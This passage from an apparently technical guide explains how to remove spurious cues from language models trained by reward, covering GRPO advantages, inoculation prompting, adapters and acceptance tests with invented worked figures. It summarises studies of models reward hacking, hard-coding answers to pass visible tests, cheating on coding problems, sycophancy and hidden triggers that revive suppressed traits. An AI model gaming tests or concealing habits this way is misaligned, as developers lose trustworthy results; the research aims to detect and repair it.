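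Averaged over many samples, both versions produce the same update because the baseline's effect cancels out. They differ when batches are small and the agent nearly always has the key when it reaches the last cell. Accordingly, larger batches helped agents trained on Q in two of Suau's three environments.

In all three, agents trained on either measure did well in the usual layout, but only those trained on the advantage also did well when Suau forced them off their usual path. The results are averages over ten seeds. In the maze with the green and purple signals, the agent trained on Q ended up ignoring the signal everywhere except at the start. The agent trained on the advantage kept using the signal and varying its route.

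In the earlier study of policy confounding, PPO agents failed such tests even though PPO uses advantages. Suau's explanation is that most versions of PPO rescale the advantages in each batch, which undoes the shrinking. Agents trained with this rescaling did fail in the key corridor.

GRPO also divides by a standard deviation, but calculates it within the group of rollouts for one prompt. If 99% of a large group are right, a right answer has an advantage of 0.01 before the division and 0.10 after it. GRPO may therefore lose much of the benefit, but this is an inference, and Suau draws no conclusions about complex tasks. *ReCo* (2026) makes a related change to GRPO, dividing each response's contribution by its expected count in the group. The change is meant to keep the model's reasoning varied, not to remove cues.

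A baseline does nothing about the tag on the developer's questions, because all the rollouts for a question share it.

### Rewarding the decision instead of the outcome

The developer can also directly reward the decision that the cue affects, as Yang and colleagues did with their penalty for unnecessary tool calls. The model then gets feedback on that decision even when it doesn't change the answer. However, this adds a second grader, which may accidentally favor some responses in ways that an answer key can't.

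Suppose the judge wrongly approves 20% of needless searches that don't follow the sentence "I should verify this" and 30% of those that do. If each needless search it catches is penalized 0.5 points, the average penalty is 0.40 without the sentence and 0.35 with it. Dropping the search would raise the reward more, but as long as the model still makes needless searches, GRPO will also strengthen the sentence.

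The judge may also respond to the original cue. If it interprets "[short answer]" as a request to look something up, it will approve searches on tagged sums, and the new reward will strengthen the habit it was meant to remove. The developer should hide the tag from the judge and score matched pairs of rollouts, with and without phrases such as "I should verify this."

She can measure whether the tool helps without the judge by having the model attempt each question eight times with search and eight times without. This takes a lot of compute, and the estimate for a single question is imprecise. If the model succeeds in seven of eight attempts either way, the margin of error on the difference is about 32 percentage points, so she would have to pool the results from many similar questions.

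For the tag, it makes sense to balance the questions first, because that adds no new grader. If the model still searches needlessly on balanced questions, a reward for decisions is more useful. She should then test factual questions as well as sums, in case the model has stopped making searches it needs.

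## Retraining a model that has already learned the cue

Fixing the data or the reward stops further reinforcement of a habit, but it may leave the existing habit intact. A developer whose model searches whenever it sees "[short answer]" has six main options, some of which she can combine.

| Option | Works best when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Continue training with the cue no longer tied to success | Following the cue lowers the success rate | No steady push against a harmless habit |
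| Train on cases where following the cue fails, or penalise it | She knows the cue and can build such cases | May also suppress the behaviour where it is needed |
| Retrain only the last layer | The model is a classifier or a reward model | Earlier layers keep the cue |
| Return to an earlier checkpoint | A saved copy without the habit exists | Loses all later training |
| Add an instruction | She needs a stopgap today | The habit stays in the model |
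| Retrain an earlier checkpoint with inoculation prompts | She can describe the fault but can't correct the data | Similar prompts may bring the habit back |

### Why a habit can outlast its reward

Suppose the developer balances her questions and continues training with GRPO. On one tagged sum, five of the eight rollouts make a needless search and three go straight to the calculator. If all eight answers are right, every advantage is 0 and the update changes nothing. If one answer is wrong, its rollout gets an advantage of −2.65 and the other seven get +0.38 each.

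| The wrong rollout | Chance, if searching makes no difference | Net push on searching |
|---|---|---|
| Searched | 5/8 | 4 × 0.38 − 2.65 = −1.13 |
| Did not search | 3/8 | 5 × 0.38 = +1.89 |

The average push is 5/8 × (−1.13) + 3/8 × 1.89 = 0. Chance may strengthen or weaken the habit in a particular run, but nothing steadily weakens it. This is unlike extinction in animals, where an unrewarded response fades. If the developer withheld every reward, all the advantages would be 0 and the model would go on searching as before.

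If searching instead lowers the chance of a right answer from 90% to 70%, the average push in such a group is about −0.9. But GRPO can make this comparison only in groups that contain both kinds of rollout. When a model searches 95% of the time, all eight rollouts search in 66% of groups (0.95⁸), and those groups provide no evidence about the effect of searching. A short round of SFT on tagged sums solved with the calculator could restore enough variety for GRPO to work.

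Many training setups also include a KL penalty, which discourages the model from moving far from a reference model. If the reference is a copy from before the model learned the habit, the penalty pulls the search rate back down. If the reference already has the habit, the penalty helps preserve it. Yang and colleagues trained without this penalty, so neither effect applied to their models.

### Making the cue costly

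To train the model consistently against the cue, the developer has to ensure that following it lowers the reward. One way is to allow only one tool call per question, so that a model that searches on a large sum can't also use the calculator. She would then have to test the model without this limit, since users won't have it.

A penalty for needless searches, like the one Yang and colleagues used, is more direct. But they appear to have applied it from the start of training, so their result shows that a penalty can prevent the habit but leaves open whether it can remove one the model has already learned.

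*IR³* (2026) deals with models that already exploit their reward. It first splits an estimate of that reward into a clean part and a part that rewards the exploit, and then proposes four repairs:

- Reward only the clean part.
- Subtract the exploit part, so that exploiting it costs reward.
- Set a ceiling on the exploit, with a penalty that grows while the model is above the ceiling and relaxes when it is below.
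- Sample several responses and select those that score well after the subtraction.

The first repair only removes the incentive, so under GRPO a harmless habit may persist. The ceiling is useful when the developer can't guess the right size of penalty. She could cap needless searches at 2% of rollouts and let the penalty adjust automatically.

### Retraining the last layer

*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson, 2022) proposes a way to repair classifiers that takes much less compute. The developer freezes every layer except the last, and retrains that layer on a small dataset in which every combination of cue and label is equally common. The method assumes that ordinary training has already taught the network the features that matter, and that only the last layer's weighting of them is wrong.

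Suppose the last layer receives one number for "needs a fact" and another for the tag, and gives the tag twice the weight. On balanced data the tag no longer helps, so retraining can raise the weight on "needs a fact" and bring the tag's weight close to zero. If the earlier layers have merged the two numbers into one, no choice of last-layer weights can separate them.

Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) tested last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* They found that it can improve accuracy on the worst group, but the retrained models remain susceptible to spurious cues.

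The method should also work fairly well for reward models, which calculate a single score from the last hidden state. It is less suited to changing how a language model chooses tools, because the last layer helps produce every word the model writes and the decision to search may have formed many layers earlier.

### Going back, or adding an instruction

If the developer saved checkpoints, she can run the cue test on each and restart from the last one without the habit. Suppose the tag raises searches by 0 points at the start of training, 2 points after 10 steps, 11 after 20 and 22 after 30. The habit has probably begun to form by step 10, even if a rise of 2 points looks acceptable, so the starting model is safer. Starting again loses little training after 30 steps but a great deal after several months.

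No published experiment seems to compare this with continued training. The model never has to unlearn anything, but she has to correct everything that taught the habit, including SFT examples. Those examples may be how the goblins reached GPT-5.5.

An instruction such as "use search only for facts" takes minutes to write, but the evidence that instructions work on their own is poor. As a baseline in *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) trained models on faulty data and added a corrective instruction only when testing. The best of seven such instructions only slightly reduced one model's learned tendency to agree with users' wrong answers, and the instruction made only a small difference for a model that had learned a spurious cue in restaurant reviews.

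### Asking for the unwanted behaviour

Inoculation prompting is used when the training examples contain a bad habit. The developer adds a request for that habit to each training prompt and leaves the request out when people use the model. Because the request already calls for the habit, training is less likely to make it the model's default.

Wichers and colleagues sketch the effect with a simple formula:

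change in the default habit = k × (D − E)

D is the level of the habit that training rewards, and E is how strongly the model shows the habit before training when the prompt contains the request. The factor k measures how much of training's effect carries over to prompts without the request. In a small test with GPT-4.1 mini, k was usually close to 1.

Suppose every training example shows the habit, so D is 100%. If the model shows the habit 5% of the time with a neutral prompt before training, training adds about 95 points. If a request in the prompt already raises the rate to 90%, training adds only about 10 points.

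The formula also suggests why inoculation is better at preventing a habit than removing one. If a model already searches on 60% of tagged sums, whether or not it is asked to, and the training examples contain searches at the same rate, D − E is 0 and the default stays at 60%. This is why the table pairs inoculation with an earlier checkpoint.

Wichers and colleagues tested the method in four SFT settings. The one closest to the tag used restaurant reviews, each with a list of the topics it mentioned. In the training data, reviews that mentioned ambiance always had a score of 3 or 4, and the others had 0, 1 or 2. The test data reversed this, so a model that relied on ambiance would do badly.

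On average over at least 10 training runs, the best inoculation prompt recovered most of the accuracy lost to the spurious cue. The prompts described the correlation, for instance that reviews in the ambiance category have higher sentiment. Prompts that named the wrong topic, such as shoe size, worked much less well.

In a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After training with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the model answered new questions in English, often in capitals.

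Another of their experiments is useful for a developer who suspects a cue but can't identify it. They trained a model on 6,000 examples of insecure code with a special marker in the prompt and 6,000 examples of secure code without it. Without inoculation, the marker made the model behave badly on unrelated questions. An inoculation prompt that mentioned "an unusual token" without naming the marker largely prevented this. Prompts that didn't mention a trigger at all were much less effective.

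### Inoculation during training by reward

With GRPO, the model writes its own training examples, so asking for bad behaviour also produces more of it. *Countdown-Code*, the study of cheating on coding problems, used GRPO with an inoculation prompt to train two Qwen models. Both cheated nearly 100% of the time during training, but the cheating almost disappeared in testing without the prompt.

Anthropic's researchers reported that inoculation reduced emergent misalignment from reward hacking by 75–90% in production training, according to *Inoculation Adapters* (Riché, Tan and colleagues, 2026). Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that develops from training on a narrow fault, such as cheating on code. The figure therefore measures the reduction in that broader misbehaviour, not in the cheating itself.

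In *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, Africa and Holmes (2026) add that Anthropic used the method in high-risk training settings for Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview. They also cite a 2026 study in which the method gave only partial protection against reward hacking.

Alex Mallen, who worked on the SFT experiments by Wichers and colleagues, points out that Anthropic's general prompts worked well in training by reward, whereas SFT needed specific ones. This is plausibly because a model trained by reward writes its own response to the prompt, so the two tend to match. In SFT, someone else wrote the examples, and a general prompt may not match the particular fault they contain.

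### Where inoculation fails

The prompt's wording can matter a great deal. In the experiment on agreeing with wrong answers, a prompt telling the model to "behave" as if the user's solution were right became much less effective when "behave" was changed to "respond". Testing candidate prompts on the model before training helps to rule out bad ones. In the four cases where Wichers and colleagues could measure it, prompts that produced the habit more strongly before training tended to inoculate better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. Inoculation also seemed to weaken with longer training in two of their settings.

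Inoculation can also block behavior that the model should learn. In one test, Wichers and colleagues wanted a model to learn empathy but not playfulness. Asking for playful answers during training blocked both, probably because playful answers also tend to be empathetic. Asking a model to search on tagged questions might likewise make it search less often when it needs to.

It can also remove too little. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* finds that inoculated models rarely correct a user's false claim, even if they affirm it less often. In the tag example, the equivalent would be a model that no longer searches when it sees a tagged sum but still doesn't use the calculator.

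A more basic problem is that the model may keep the habit and show it when a prompt includes the request. Africa and Holmes trained Qwen3.6-27B on programming answers that only returned the value needed to pass a visible test. They then measured this hard-coding on new problems. The middle results column covers prompts that contain the inoculation request or a close variant.

| Training | Hard-coding, other prompts | Hard-coding, when requested | Correct code |
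|---|---|---|---|
| No inoculation | 96.3% | 96.1% | not reported |
| English request, plus clean examples | 4.9% | 75.6% | 65.4% |
| New token, plus clean examples | 4.4% | 29.7% | 65.1% |

The original model hard-coded 31.5% of its answers when asked to. After inoculation with an English request, it did so more than twice as often, so the training had strengthened the habit and tied it to the request. Africa and Holmes therefore replaced the request with a new token, an invented word that they taught the model beforehand and deleted before use so that users can't type it. The model trained this way hard-coded answers on request about as often as the original.

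But the token didn't work for every habit. For sycophancy, Qwen with the token affirmed wrong answers without being asked in 27.4% of cases, compared with 17.7% after English inoculation. Africa and Holmes conclude that their method hides a habit rather than deleting it. In two of three models, an attacker with access to the parameters could partly restore a hidden trait.

Few users would deliberately ask for needless searches, so accidental triggers are the greater worry with the tag. Riché and colleagues found that a prompt can revive an inoculated trait if it negates the original request, copies its structure or shares a keyword with it. Telling the model not to search just because it sees a tag might therefore make it do so.

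Riché and Warncke explain part of this in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. Any fixed prompt used throughout training, whatever the prompt says, can make what the model learns depend on that prompt. Rephrasing the prompt from example to example helped wanted traits carry over, but it also brought back unwanted ones. The prompt's meaning still matters, because Tan and colleagues found that a similarly worded prompt that didn't mention the fault gave no protection against emergent misalignment.

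Riché and colleagues replaced the inoculation prompt with an adapter, a small set of extra parameters. They trained the adapter to produce the unwanted trait, froze it, and kept it attached while they trained a second adapter on the faulty data. Then they discarded the first. The basic version created no new accidental triggers in their three tests, but it kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompts did. Adapters can also handle traits that no prompt will produce, such as writing in a cipher the model has never seen. The margins of error across nine setups were wide, so it's unclear how much better adapters are overall.

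### When one shortcut replaces another

Removing one cue can make a model rely more on another. The survey *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (2024) cites this finding from Li and colleagues, who called it a "Whac-A-Mole dilemma" in their 2023 paper.

A toy model shows how this can happen. Suppose three features always agree in training: whether the question needs a fact, whether it has the tag and whether it comes from a trivia file. Each is +1 when it favours searching and −1 when it favours the calculator. Training raises their weights equally until the total score reaches 3. The developer then starts again with the tag assigned at random, so the score can come only from the other two features.

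| Training data | Weight of need | Weight of tag | Weight of file | Score for an untagged sum from the trivia file |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three agree | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 − 1 + 1 = −1 |
| Tag randomised | 1.5 | 0 | 1.5 | −1.5 + 1.5 = 0 |

The first model correctly chooses the calculator because the question and the missing tag outweigh the misleading file. The second no longer responds to the tag, but on this sum it is as likely to choose the calculator as not. If we tested only its response to the tag, the retraining would look completely successful.

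How often this happens in language models trained by reward is still unknown. Yang and colleagues planted only one cue per run, so their experiments couldn't show it. The 2024 survey lists interactions between shortcuts as a subject for future research. In the meantime, the developer should measure every cue flagged in her attribute table before and after retraining, not just the one she meant to remove.

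### Checking the repair

A retest under the conditions of the retraining is the least informative one, as in the experiments on extinction in rats. The categories that Riché and colleagues used to search for hidden triggers can be adapted to the tag:

| Kind of change | Example |
|---|---|
| New wording | "[brief reply]" |
| Negation | "[not a short answer]" |
| Same form, different content | "[item 4471]" |
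| Shared keyword | "In short, what is 48,213 × 977?" |
| Related setting | A system prompt for a quiz show |

Riché and colleagues collected 40 answers to each of 48 questions for each trigger prompt. They also had an automated auditor hold 20 conversations with each model. They pooled the 50 most harmful prompts found for each model and tried them all on every model, so that each was also tested against triggers discovered in the others. They call a clean result only weak evidence that no triggers exist.

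If the developer plans to reuse the retrained model's answers for SFT, she should also check that the next model won't learn the cue from them. To do this, she can fine-tune a clean model on a sample of the answers and run the cue test on the result. Reading the answers isn't enough, because a trait can pass to a new model through examples that don't visibly contain it. Tan and colleagues found early signs that inoculation can reduce this kind of transfer.

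### A worked acceptance test

The developer should set her limits before she retrains, so she can't adjust them to suit the result. For the tag, she might require the whole 95% interval for the cue effect to lie between −3 and +3 points. Search cues had effects of up to 1.8 points even in the models that Yang and colleagues trained without them, so a model that never learned the cue could fail a much stricter limit. *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* uses the same 3-point margin to judge whether inoculation works equally well on different models.

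With 500 sums, each tested with and without the tag, suppose the model searches on 10 only with the tag and on 5 only without it. The effect is +1.0 points, and the paired formula gives a margin of

1.96 × √(10 + 5 − 5² / 500) / 500 = 0.015, or 1.5 points

The interval runs from −0.5 to +2.5, so the model passes. With 100 sums and the same rates, the margin would be 3.4 points and the model couldn't pass. This is deliberate, because otherwise almost any model would pass a test that was too small.

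The table shows the full test with invented results. The file check compares the effect of the trivia file before and after retraining. The last row compares two clean models, one fine-tuned on the repaired model's answers and the other on answers from a model that never had the habit.

| Check | Sample | Limit (points) | Result (points) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tag effect in the old model | 500 pairs | Interval above +10 | +16.5 to +23.5 | Pass |
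| Tag effect after retraining | 500 pairs | Interval within ±3 | −0.5 to +2.5 | Pass |
| "[brief reply]" after retraining | 500 pairs | Interval within ±3 | +4.1 to +9.1 | Fail |
| Change in the effect of the trivia file | 500 pairs | Interval within ±3 | −1.7 to +2.5 | Pass |
| Change in searches on factual questions | 500 questions | Interval above −5 | −4.7 to +0.7 | Pass |
| Change in ordinary accuracy | 1,000 questions | Interval above −3 | −2.4 to +1.2 | Pass |
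| Difference in tag effect between the two clean models | 500 pairs each | Interval within ±3 | −1.6 to +2.6 | Pass |

The first row checks that the test can detect the habit. If the old model doesn't show it, the other passes are meaningless. The row for factual questions catches a model that has stopped searching altogether. Measuring accuracy takes 1,000 questions because answers change from right to wrong more often than the model makes a needless search.

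An interval that crosses its limit counts as a failure until more data shows whether the result is within the limit. This rule is strict when there are many wordings to test. If a repaired model has a 95% chance of passing on each of six wordings, and the results are independent, it passes all six only 74% of the time. The developer can retest each failed wording once on 2,000 new pairs, provided she decides this in advance and keeps the wording in the test set.

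This test applies to a single model, so she needs several seeds to claim that the retraining method works. Suppose five retrained models have tag effects of 0.4, 1.0, 0.2, 1.6 and 0.8 points. The mean is 0.8 with a margin of error of 0.7, so the method passes. If the fourth model's effect were 9.0 points instead, the mean would be only 2.3, but the interval would run from −2.4 to +7.0 and the method would fail. She could still release one of the other four models if it passed every check in the table.

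The model in the table passes on the original tag but fails on "[brief reply]", so it has learned to ignore only the original tag. The developer should add tags with many different wordings to her balanced questions, retrain and repeat the whole test. If she trains on "[brief reply]", she can no longer use it to test the model on new wordings, so she has to set aside others that the model has never seen.
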